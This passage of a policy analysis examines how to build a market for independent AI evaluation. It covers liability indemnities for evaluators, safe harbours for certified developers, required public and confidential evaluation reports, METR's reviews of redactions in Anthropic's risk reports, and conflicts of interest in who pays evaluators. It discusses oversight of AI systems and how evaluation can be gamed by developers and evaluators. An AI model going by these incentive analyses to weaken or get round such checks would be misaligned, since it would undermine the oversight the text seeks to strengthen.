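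An exploitative contract might make the evaluator pay for any leak, however it happened, or require it to cover the developer's losses if a victim sued them both. A government indemnity could make such terms more common, because evaluators would have less reason to resist them and developers would have more reason to ask for them. Public money would then insure the developer. A government could prevent this by refusing to cover any liability that an evaluator accepted by contract beyond what the law imposed. It could also publish a standard contract that sets a reasonable limit on the evaluator's liability.

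The rest of the design involves choices about scope, exclusions, limits and timing:

- **Scope.** The indemnity could cover a single evaluation or everything an approved evaluator does. It should also specify whether it pays for legal defence, settlements and damages, and whether it protects people who write tests as well as those who run them. The memo is mainly concerned with the writers, who are probably harder to sue because somebody else decides how to use their tests.
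- **Exclusions.** A government would normally refuse to pay for fraud, for serious departures from the agreed method and for conflicts of interest that the evaluator hid.
- **Cap and retained share.** The government could pay no more than a fixed sum per claim, and only after the evaluator had paid the first part.
- **Expiry.** Somebody may sue in 2031 over a report from 2028. If cover stopped for all claims on a fixed date, evaluators would face the risk alone just when it became real. It would be better to cover work done before the end date, whenever the claim arrives, but then the government's liability would last much longer than the memo's "next 2-4 years".

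A government could easily underestimate the cost of assuming evaluators' liability, because most years would probably bring no claims. Suppose it covers ten evaluators, each with a 2% yearly chance of a $20 million claim. The average cost is $4 million a year, less than AISI's £5 million Challenge Fund. If the claims were independent, there would be an 18% chance of at least one in any year and a 55% chance over four years. They might not be independent, since several evaluators could have tested the model that caused an accident. If all ten faced claims in the same year, the government would owe $200 million, so it would need either a reserve or clear authority to spend that much.

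### What four precedents show

The nearest American example of a government indemnity is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers would cover nuclear power stations for only $60 million, far less than a serious accident might cost. The act required operators to buy that cover, promised up to $500 million more from the federal government and capped total liability at $560 million. Operators paid a small fee for the indemnity, which was $90,000 a year for a reactor with a thermal capacity of three million kilowatts.

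Congress intended this as temporary help for a new industry and set it to end after ten years. It has since extended the act repeatedly, most recently in 2024, to the end of 2065. But the government no longer indemnifies large commercial reactors. Under amendments passed in 1975, reactor operators promised to contribute to a common pool after any major accident, and by 1982 the pool was large enough to replace the federal money. The pool is now roughly $16 billion. Insurers rather than taxpayers paid the claims after the Three Mile Island accident.

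The act's history suggests that private cover can replace public cover, but the change took 25 years and required an industry with dozens of rich companies. A pool of AI evaluators with 20 staff each could not raise much money, whereas a pool of developers could, and it would put the cost on the companies that profit from the models. The liability cap has lasted longer than the indemnity, so a government should not assume that legal protection will end on time just because its founders called it temporary.

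The SAFETY Act of 2002 encourages companies to sell anti-terrorism products and services without using public money to pay claims against them. A seller applies to the US Department of Homeland Security, which examines the product and decides how much liability insurance the seller must carry. If somebody sues the seller over the product after a terrorist attack, the seller owes no more than that amount. Sellers whose products pass a stricter review get a further defence, which claimants can overcome only by showing that the seller deceived the department or deliberately withheld information.

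This combines a cap on damages with compulsory insurance. It would suit evaluators in some ways, because it replaces a potentially ruinous liability with an insurance premium and includes a check on competence. But victims bear any loss above the insured amount. Officials must also be able to judge a product before granting protection, and few can yet judge a test for dangerous AI abilities. The act has had little testing in court. MGM Resorts invoked it after the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, but settled with the victims before any court decided whether it applied.

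The other two precedents show what can happen without an indemnity. The French company PIP made breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved material. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company appointed by PIP, had audited PIP's quality system. Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017) recounts that Elisabeth Schmitt had her implants removed after the French authorities discovered the fraud. PIP had become insolvent, so she sued TÜV.

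German courts dismissed Schmitt's claim because they found that TÜV had not breached its duties. Germany's highest civil court then referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice, as CMS's *PIP-case* (2017) explains. That court ruled in February 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise inspections or test the implants themselves, but had to act on any evidence that a device might break the rules. It also ruled that the certifier's role is to protect the people who use the devices. Palmer and Campbell's *Defective medical devices* (2017) emphasises that national law determined whether those people could sue. Schmitt finally lost in Germany that year. In France, a court in Toulon found TÜV liable to other claimants in 2013, an appeal court reversed this in 2015, and another appeal court found it negligent in 2021.

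The law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) asked whether the EU ruling had increased uncertainty. Its article is very probably the one that the Oxford memo cites in support of assumed liability. The case supports the memo's worry about legal uncertainty, since a certifier fought claims over the same fraud for years and courts in neighbouring countries reached different conclusions. It gives less support for an indemnity. TÜV was a large company that could afford the litigation, and the threat of such claims gives certifiers a reason to check more carefully. Victims also turned to TÜV because the manufacturer could not pay, whereas leading AI developers have far more money than their evaluators, so most victims would sue the developer first. An evaluator would be most likely to face claims after a catastrophe whose costs exceeded what the developer could pay, or after a failure by a small company.

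Credit-rating agencies show how quickly a profession can withdraw when its legal liability changes. Companies that sell bonds to the American public must file a document for investors, and the experts they quote in it can be liable for errors. A 1982 rule exempted the main rating agencies from this liability. The Dodd-Frank Act repealed the exemption in July 2010, after the agencies had given high ratings to mortgage securities that later failed. The agencies responded by refusing to let companies quote their ratings in these documents.

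This created an immediate problem because other rules required the documents for many asset-backed bonds to include a rating. Ford's finance company could not go ahead with a bond sale. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission promised not to act against issuers that left the ratings out, at first for six months and then indefinitely. The agencies kept rating bonds without accepting liability for ratings in those documents.

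An AI evaluator could do much the same by working for a developer but refusing to let it publish the results under the evaluator's name. A government that imposes new liability at the same time as a duty to publish evaluations might therefore get fewer useful reports. But the exemption from liability hadn't produced careful ratings either. It was not the only cause, because the companies selling the securities paid for the ratings, but it removed one cost of being lenient. The ratings and PIP cases together suggest that governments should tell evaluators in advance what they will be liable for and keep the amount insurable, without removing liability altogether.

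### Whether an indemnity rewards careless work

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when somebody else will pay. In the earlier example, leniency cost $200,000 on average because it carried a 5% chance of a $4 million sanction. Suppose $3 million of that sanction was damages and the rest was lost business. An indemnity that paid the damages would cut the sanction to $1 million and the expected cost of leniency to $50,000. Honesty would still cost $500,000, so the financial advantage of a lenient report would grow from $300,000 to $450,000. The chance of detection would have to exceed 50% for honesty to be cheaper, compared with 12.5% without the indemnity.

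The same indemnity would also make it easier to enter the market. It would remove $400,000 a year in expected legal costs and so cut the number of engagements the evaluator needed from 12 to ten. However, evaluations would be less accurate.

An indemnity can exclude gross negligence and dishonesty, which deals with evaluators that invent results or knowingly hide a dangerous one. But leniency is often subtler. An evaluator may stop trying to elicit an ability a little early, or describe an ambiguous result as reassuring. A claimant could perhaps show that this was careless, but would find it much harder to prove recklessness or dishonesty. If courts found gross negligence in one in five of the cases where somebody detected leniency, the average sanction would be $1.6 million and leniency would cost the evaluator $80,000. The exclusion would then restore only $30,000 of the $150,000 that the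 indemnity removed.

A broader exclusion would exclude more careless work but leave honest evaluators less certain that the government would pay. If the indemnity excluded all negligence, it would cover little more than the cost of successful defences, because most claims by investors and victims would allege negligence. Cover for defence costs alone might still be valuable to a small organisation. The government could pay the lawyers during the case and recover the money if a court found that the evaluator had acted dishonestly.

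The moral-hazard calculation also overstates how much an indemnity would weaken small evaluators' incentive to be careful. A company with $1 million in assets and no insurance cannot pay $3 million in damages. It would go bankrupt and the victim would lose the rest, so the threat of a larger judgment does little to make it more careful. Much of the benefit of an indemnity would go to victims, as money they would otherwise not receive. This is a better argument for an indemnity than the memo's, though it applies just as well to compulsory insurance.

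A government can also compensate victims and punish the evaluator separately. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the US Department of Energy indemnifies the contractors that run its nuclear sites, even for gross negligence, because Congress wanted accident victims to be compensated regardless of fault. In 1988 Congress added fines for contractors that break safety rules. The equivalent for AI evaluators would be a fine or loss of accreditation that the indemnity did not cover. Alternatively, the government could indemnify only evaluators that keep full logs and let officials inspect them. If this raised the chance of detection from 5% to 20%, leniency would again cost $200,000 with the indemnity in place. Honesty would still cost more than that, but the indemnity would no longer add to the incentive to be lenient.

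Moral hazard matters less when the government commissions the evaluation, because the evaluator is unlikely to lose its client by honestly reporting bad results. The government also sets the method and can see the work. A capped indemnity that leaves the evaluator liable for a small share of losses would be much easier to justify for these evaluations than for those that developers buy. It would still help newcomers, who could build a record on government projects before buying their own insurance and taking on private clients.

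### Protection for developers who pass

Some proposals protect the developer instead of the evaluator. Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that chose to join. A certified developer would be immune from lawsuits over harm caused by other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would remain liable for harm from its own use of a model, for instance if one escaped during internal testing and defrauded people. Ball also suggests weaker versions, such as one without full immunity for incidents that cause more than $500 million of property damage.

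Ball compares AI with electricity and telephone networks, whose operators are generally not liable for crimes customers commit with them. Without the plan, judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first important AI standards, one unusual case at a time. Ball adds that only about half the money paid in American injury lawsuits reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal scheme for people injured by vaccines. That comparison gives the plan little support, because the plan includes no scheme to compensate people who could no longer sue.

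The plan would increase demand for outside assessment by making a certificate valuable. It would also increase the pressure on certifiers to be lenient, because a developer denied a certificate would lose its immunity and have a strong reason to try another certifier. As a safeguard, Ball would let the government revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove protection from every developer it certified and so give developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But a government might hesitate to punish careful companies for a competitor's accident, and Ball accepts that the power is blunt and suited only to serious misconduct.

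California considered a version of this idea in SB 813. The March 2025 text, the first to include it, made certification an affirmative defence, meaning that a certified developer could defeat a claim even if the claimant proved negligence. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier, and Ball was a fellow there. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the defence would have protected both the developer of a certified system and the companies that used it, for anything short of intentional misconduct. In its example, a company notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue either the company or the developer.

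The committee's analysis also warned that certifiers competing for clients would lower their standards, and that the only penalty for a bad certifier would be losing its official status. A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill as a flexible way to keep up with the technology. The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good standards, and that victims should not lose their rights if the standards were poor.

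The bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would have assumed that a certified developer had taken due care until the claimant produced evidence to the contrary. The author removed this protection too when rewriting the bill around a state commission. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) describes the rewritten version of 5 January 2026.

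Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports. Under the law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A developer can cite the audit as evidence of care, and a claimant can answer that it was too narrow or that the developer ignored its warnings. The Consumer Attorneys said courts could already do something close to this. Failing to meet one of the law's standards does not create liability on its own. The law gives auditors no indemnity, liability cap or safe harbour.

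The final law is better for accuracy than either earlier version, because a developer can no longer win its case with a lenient audit. Victims' lawyers will also have a reason to examine audits closely, which may make leniency easier to detect. However, an honest audit can supply evidence against the developer that paid for it. Since the law does not require audits, some developers may prefer not to commission one.

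Brundage and colleagues describe a protection that might reduce this problem. A developer that found a violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it promptly and corrected it would face a smaller penalty or none, except in serious or bad-faith cases. This would reward developers for finding and fixing problems, rather than for passing an audit as Ball's plan does. An evaluator that reported bad news would then be helping its client, and the client would be less likely to drop it.

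## Required reports on evaluations, public and confidential

Because developers run most AI evaluations themselves, outsiders usually learn only what developers choose to publish about them. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments could require two reports. A developer would publish one on the evaluations it had developed or run, leaving out information that might endanger public safety or its intellectual property, and give public bodies a more comprehensive version. Governments might also require developers to pre-register some internal safety evaluations.

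This rule would require developers to report the tests they run but wouldn't require them to run any, so a developer that did no testing would have almost nothing to report. It differs from incident reporting, which covers things that have already gone wrong, and from an audit, in which somebody checks the developer's claims. The memo doesn't propose deadlines or penalties, or specify who would decide which passages were too sensitive to publish.

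The two versions would serve different readers.

| Reader | Version | What the reader could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rival evaluators | Public | Reuse good methods, repeat tests and see which risks nobody is testing |
| Business customers | Public | Compare models' safeguards before choosing one |
| Insurers | Public, or more under a confidentiality agreement | Decide whether to cover a developer or its customers, and at what price |
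| Researchers | Public | Check whether the results support the developer's conclusions |
| Regulators and AISIs | Confidential | Check that the public version is a fair summary, and ask for further tests |

The public version matters more for creating a market, because evaluators and most of their potential customers would see only that version. The confidential version would mainly help governments oversee developers.

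### Pre-registration

A developer can describe every test in its report accurately and still mislead readers by leaving other tests out. Suppose a model can carry out a certain cyberattack, but each test has a 30% chance of missing this because the tasks are badly chosen or the model's tools break. A developer that runs one test and publishes the result has a 30% chance of giving false reassurance. If it runs five independent tests and publishes only the most reassuring result, the chance rises to 83%. Readers would have no reason to suspect that the developer had run four other tests.

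With pre-registration, the developer would file a short plan before each test, stating what it would measure, how, and which score would count as dangerous. If the developer registered five tests but reported only one, a regulator could ask what happened to the other four. The developer also couldn't raise the danger threshold after seeing the score.

Medicine provides good evidence that required reporting matters. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration with their publication in journals. The agency considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the remaining 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that suggested the drug had worked, and only three were published in a way that matched the agency's view. The researchers could find the unpublished trials only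 because the agency had a list.

The biology trial by Hong and colleagues shows the same safeguard working in AI evaluation. The gap between the groups was more striking in cell culture, but the researchers had declared beforehand that completing all three core tasks would be their main outcome, so they had to report that result first.

Pre-registration would be easier to evade in AI than in medicine. A clinical trial takes years and involves many hospitals and patients, but a developer can run an automated test in an afternoon, see the result and then register the version it likes. A regulator would need access to computer logs to detect this. Elicitation also depends on trial and error, so requiring developers to register every attempt would slow down good testers most. A better rule would probably let developers experiment freely and require them to register only the final tests on which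 they will base a release decision.

A detailed public register could also reveal the test questions. The developer could instead file its plan confidentially or publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code computed from the document. The code would no longer match if anyone later changed a word of the plan.

### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

After vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of experts for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the experts (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. They recommended requiring developers to publish information and having independent parties verify it, an approach they called "trust but verify". Three months after the report, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety information.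 New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which it later amended to resemble California's law. The EU's reporting rules are in the AI Act and its Code of Practice.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| What the public gets | A safety framework and, for each new model, a summary of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Broadly the same | A summary of the framework and model report, where this is needed to assess or reduce the risk |
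| What the government gets | Summaries of the risks from internal use of models, normally every three months, and reports of serious incidents within 15 days | Broadly the same, but incident reports within 72 hours | The full model report by the time of release |
| What developers may remove | Trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety. They must describe and justify what they remove as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years | Broadly the same | From the public summary, commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards. From the Commission's copy, only what national security law requires |
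| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

None of these laws fully matches the memo's proposal, and none requires pre-registration. California requires a public report similar to the one the memo proposes, but not a fuller version for government. Developers must keep the unredacted text but have to send it only if the state asks. The separate summaries they file with the state's emergency services office cover the risks of using models inside the company.

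The EU comes closer on the confidential report. Developers who sign the Code must describe their evaluations in detail and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can then read what the model wrote and judge whether the test makes sense. But developers need to publish only a summary, and only in some cases, so rival evaluators may learn little from the most useful reports.

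The penalties also differ. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. A company that size might rather pay California's fine than publish something embarrassing, although a public finding that it broke a safety law could harm it more than the fine.

It is hard to tell how well developers are complying with the confidential duties. Developers post their frameworks on their websites and release system cards, which are long technical reports, with new models. But California exempts the filings on internal use from its public-records law. The anonymised reports that the state will publish yearly from 2027 will cover safety incidents rather than evaluations.

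Some developers publish more than the laws require. Under its own safety policy, Anthropic regularly reports on the overall risk from its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, praised the company for revealing much that it "did not have to disclose". But a company can rewrite a voluntary policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes from the previous edition in the threshold for automated research, the dates covered, the redaction rules and how outsiders review the reports. These may all be improvements, but under a legal duty the developer would not decide on such changes itself.

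### Whether reports reward good work

Thurnherr and colleagues expect required reports to encourage better evaluations, but they don't explain how. The argument depends on four premises:

- Reports contain the details that separate good tests from bad ones.
- Somebody can read those details and act on them.
- Redaction leaves them in.
- The duty does not punish developers for testing more.

If all four hold, reports make it more likely that someone will detect a lenient evaluation, which is one requirement of the accuracy condition.

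Readers can learn very little from a score without details of the evaluation. Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 45% of a set of difficult virology questions correctly. The result is alarming if expert virologists score 22% and the developer made only one quick attempt. It is much more reassuring if the experts score 90% and the developer spent weeks trying to get the best out of the model.

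A reporting standard called STREAM, published in August 2025, is meant to get this information into developers' reports. It covers tests of chemical and biological risks and groups its requirements under six questions: what threat the test relates to, how the developer built and graded it, how hard the testers tried to elicit the ability, how the model performed, how people perform on the same test, and how the developer got from these results to its conclusion about the risk. A developer could do well on the standard by fully describing a poor test, but readers could then see that the test was poor.

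Developers vary widely in how much they disclose. In 2025 the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project, checked companies' public information against 100 indicators. The average score was about 40, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. The average had been 58 a year earlier, although the researchers revised the indicators between the two editions. The index also covers subjects such as training data and energy use, so it is only a rough guide to the quality of evaluation reports.

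Close readings of individual reports give better evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey gave little information about the overall risk because of its sample size, wording and coarse questions. METR had also found in earlier research that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

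The February report also shows that developers can keep evidence from readers without redacting anything. METR wrote in its review that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any redactions. But Anthropic had relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and survey data that it only summarised, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave out the details. Requiring developers to justify each redaction would not address this, because they can simply leave sensitive evidence out of the report. It would work better to list what a report must contain, as STREAM does.

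Anthropic's August report has 186 pages, and at least a few outsiders read it, including a cybersecurity blogger who published *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) the next day. The post highlighted Anthropic's admission that its safety classifiers had had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. It also pointed out that Anthropic's best tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models now scored too well for the tests to measure further progress.

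This shows that public reports can expose weak tests, but a blogger cannot make a developer improve them. A large customer could do so by taking its business elsewhere, but few companies have staff who can compare several reports. Companies would be more likely to use a short table in a standard format. Other evaluators can read the full reports and may have the most to gain, since a saturated test is an opportunity for anyone who can build a harder one. Regulators can also act if they have staff who understand the evaluations, which is a reason to send the confidential version to an AISI as well as to the enforcement agency.

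Requiring developers to report only the tests they run can discourage testing. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, and each test independently has a 10% chance of producing a worrying result. A developer that runs two tests has a 19% chance of having to report at least one worrying result, while one that runs 20 has an 88% chance. The more careful developer will probably look worse to customers and give more evidence to anyone who sues it.

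Anthropic has taken a similar risk by writing reports and letting METR see the private versions, which made METR's criticism possible. A competitor that wrote nothing comparable would have escaped such criticism. Readers who understand this will give Anthropic credit for openness, as Mowshowitz did, but others may notice only the bad news.

Governments can deal with this by requiring developers to state, for each risk on a fixed list, whether they tested for it and why or why not. The European Code partly does this, because developers who sign it must evaluate certain major risks. California's law mostly relies on each developer's own framework, so a developer that promises fewer assessments has fewer to summarise.

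### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

METR's reviews of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 are the best available test of whether redacted reports keep the important details. The reviews concern how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. If models help build their successors, a developer may improve its models faster than outsiders can assess them.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which also read the private version, calculated from it that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97,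 and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

The public wording was true but understated the acceleration. A reader told only that the factor was below two might guess 1.2 or 1.5, and would not learn that the company was unsure whether it had passed two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. This was a forecast, not an interpretation of the August report, but it shows how far an expert's guess could be from the company's internal estimate.

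The difference mattered for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold meant to give early warning of risks from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. A reader of the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

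METR published a longer study on the same day. Brinsa recounts that between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal data on training and interviews with staff. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests and remove any non-public information before publication. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

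Readers could learn a good deal from what remained:

- **The main conclusion.** Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.
- **The benchmark evidence.** Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other plausible assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the factor could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9.
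- **The cause.** METR put roughly 80% of the speed-up down to AI, while stressing that this was a subjective estimate.
- **Unreleased models.** The study included scores for models that Anthropic used internally. As Mowshowitz points out, somebody who looked only at released models could argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change in the rate of progress. The internal models made that much harder to believe.

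METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Mowshowitz, the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop research from accelerating further. That analysis was probably among the most important parts for anyone trying to predict what would happen next.

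Readers could not check METR's conclusion without the redacted evidence. The published benchmark analysis alone is compatible with a factor of 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration. METR's greater confidence came partly from the redacted evidence, but METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have interpreted it differently.

### Whether an outsider's comment repairs the loss

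METR had negotiated the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

Such comments are most useful when little of importance is missing. METR stated of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the four developers involved had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the text noted. A reader who trusts METR therefore misses very little. After the November assessment, METR used the same kind of comment to warn readers that much was missing, but could not give them the evidence. Brinsa reports that METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

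METR's comparison of the two versions of the August report did more to repair the loss. It showed that the public wording left out an important doubt, and gave readers a number to replace it. It could also make developers more careful, since they have less to gain from a flattering public report if they expect an evaluator to compare it with the private one. But the correction came almost twelve weeks after the report, which is a long time if AI research is accelerating.

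The value of such comments also depends on the evaluator's freedom to publish, and METR's terms varied during the year. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its evaluation for the system card, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR approved the final text. For a review published in October, Anthropic could veto publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the company redacted nothing and that the reviewers did not change any conclusions. If Anthropic had used its veto, readers might never have known the review existed.

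Anthropic has proposed a stricter arrangement for a future law. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) describes it, developers would have to give an independent evaluator the unredacted risk report. The evaluator would publish a review covering, among other things, whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they were material (important enough to change a reader's view). The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise generally publish what it liked.

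In November, METR dealt thoroughly with whether the redactions were material but was less clear about whether they were appropriate. It passed on Anthropic's reason for them but, according to Brinsa, did not endorse it. Judging whether they were appropriate would mean weighing the danger of helping competitors against the public's interest in the evidence. METR could contribute technical knowledge, but a public body would have more authority to decide.

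The UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade wanted to see the evidence but has so far been unable to. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic about METR's assessment on 27 November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and described it as a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

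Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of the public version, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in private. This is the strongest argument for having two versions, because Anthropic's stated fear is that publication would help other developers, and a well-protected confidential copy would not do that.

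Anthropic could reply that every additional copy increases the risk of a leak, and that a parliamentary committee is not set up to protect industrial secrets. It might also worry about which governments would ask next. These are good reasons to choose the recipients carefully, and perhaps to make them read the report on the company's premises, but weaker reasons to refuse every government, since AISIs already handle unreleased models. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should subpoena the full report. That might work once, but Congress can only subpoena a report it knows about, whereas a regular duty to share reports would also cover those nobody had heard of.

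A badly designed reporting duty could reduce what developers show to evaluators. Anthropic gave METR this access voluntarily, and it might have given less if regulators had automatically received everything METR saw. A government could avoid this by applying the duty to the developer's own risk report, which the developer has to write whether or not it invites outside evaluators. Officials would then have received the private version, including the admission that the factor might exceed two, in August instead of November. They would still not have seen all the internal data that METR used. To test METR's interpretation of those data, a government could ask a second evaluator to study them under the same confidentiality rules and publish only whether it agreed.

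## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A second evaluator is a better check if the developer did not choose it. Developers usually choose the outsiders who test their models before release, and some also pay them. Grants, access and legal protection don't change this, so an evaluator that has all three may still lose its client by reporting a problem.

### How payment affects findings

Suppose an evaluator has spent three weeks trying to get a new model to carry out a cyberattack, and has almost succeeded. Another week might settle whether the model can do it, but the developer wants to release the model on Monday. The evaluator could ask for the extra week, or it could truthfully report that the model did not complete the attack in testing. The developer hasn't asked for a favourable report, but everyone on the evaluator's team knows that the developer provides a third of their income and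 will soon hire an evaluator for its next model.

This pressure can affect people who believe they are impartial. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. It also cites a comparison of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies themselves. The gap between their ratings was larger where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

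Repeat business can also lower standards even when every evaluator reports exactly what it finds, because developers can drop the evaluators who find problems. Suppose thorough evaluators discover a serious problem in 60% of their engagements and hasty ones in 30%, and developers drop half of the evaluators who report one. After four engagements, the hasty evaluators would still have 52% of their clients and the thorough ones only 24%.

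Evaluators can have other important ties to developers besides the fees they receive for evaluations. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s, as its main warning. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees and overlooked signs of fraud. AI evaluators may employ people who used to work for a developer and still hold shares in it, or may hope to work for a developer later.

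A developer can also influence the result by limiting what the evaluator examines. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) gives the example of an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and could gain from stricter rules. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, leading developers pledged to bring in independent outside auditors or evaluators. Desai objects that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.

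Anthropic's recent agreements show the difficulty of finding independent funding for evaluators. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the consulting company Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will fund the work directly, although it said that pooled or government money would be better. Neither source exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

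In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out its criteria for independence, which include holding no equity in the developer and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic's fees. But it helps other businesses deploy AI, so a report that damaged confidence in Claude could cost it more than its contract with Anthropic. METR, which has also begun working inside Anthropic, takes no payment for its evaluations but still needs developers to keep inviting it.

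### Four arrangements

Governments can change who pays the evaluator, who chooses it, or both.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | How an honest evaluator might still lose work |
|---|---|---|
| The developer pays | Usually the developer | The developer hires somebody else next time |
| The government pays | Usually the government | Officials dislike the result or lose their budget |
| A pooled levy pays | The managers of the fund | Developers put pressure on the fund |
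| A neutral body assigns the evaluator | The body, by lot or by published rules | The developer refuses to cooperate or lobbies for the evaluator's removal |

A government can have a neutral body assign evaluators to developers, whatever the source of funding. Who chooses the evaluator probably matters more than who pays. A developer that must pay a fixed fee to an assigned evaluator gains little influence from paying. But if the developer chooses, it can pick the evaluator most likely to reassure it, even when a public fund pays.

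When the government commissions an evaluation, the client has no product that a bad result could delay. Scale AI, which has a business interest in evaluation, proposes that agencies decide what they need to know and commission tests of the highest risks before an emergency. The evaluators would deliver their findings to the government, but the developer may still control access to the model.

Thurnherr and colleagues suggest a milder step, in which an AISI would help broker the contract. The developer would still choose and pay the evaluator, but the AISI could influence the terms. For instance, it could insist that the developer pay the full fee before anyone knows the result. A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and credit-rating agencies likewise required payment up front.

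A broker could also record when a developer drops an evaluator and what the evaluator had just reported, which might make developers hesitate to drop evaluators for reporting honestly. But a developer could still hire someone else for the next model and claim that the reason was price or expertise. Brokering is therefore useful mainly where a government lacks the power to assign evaluators.

### The trial in Gujarat

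The best experimental evidence comes from environmental audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required certain highly polluting factories to have an annual audit. Each factory hired and paid an auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

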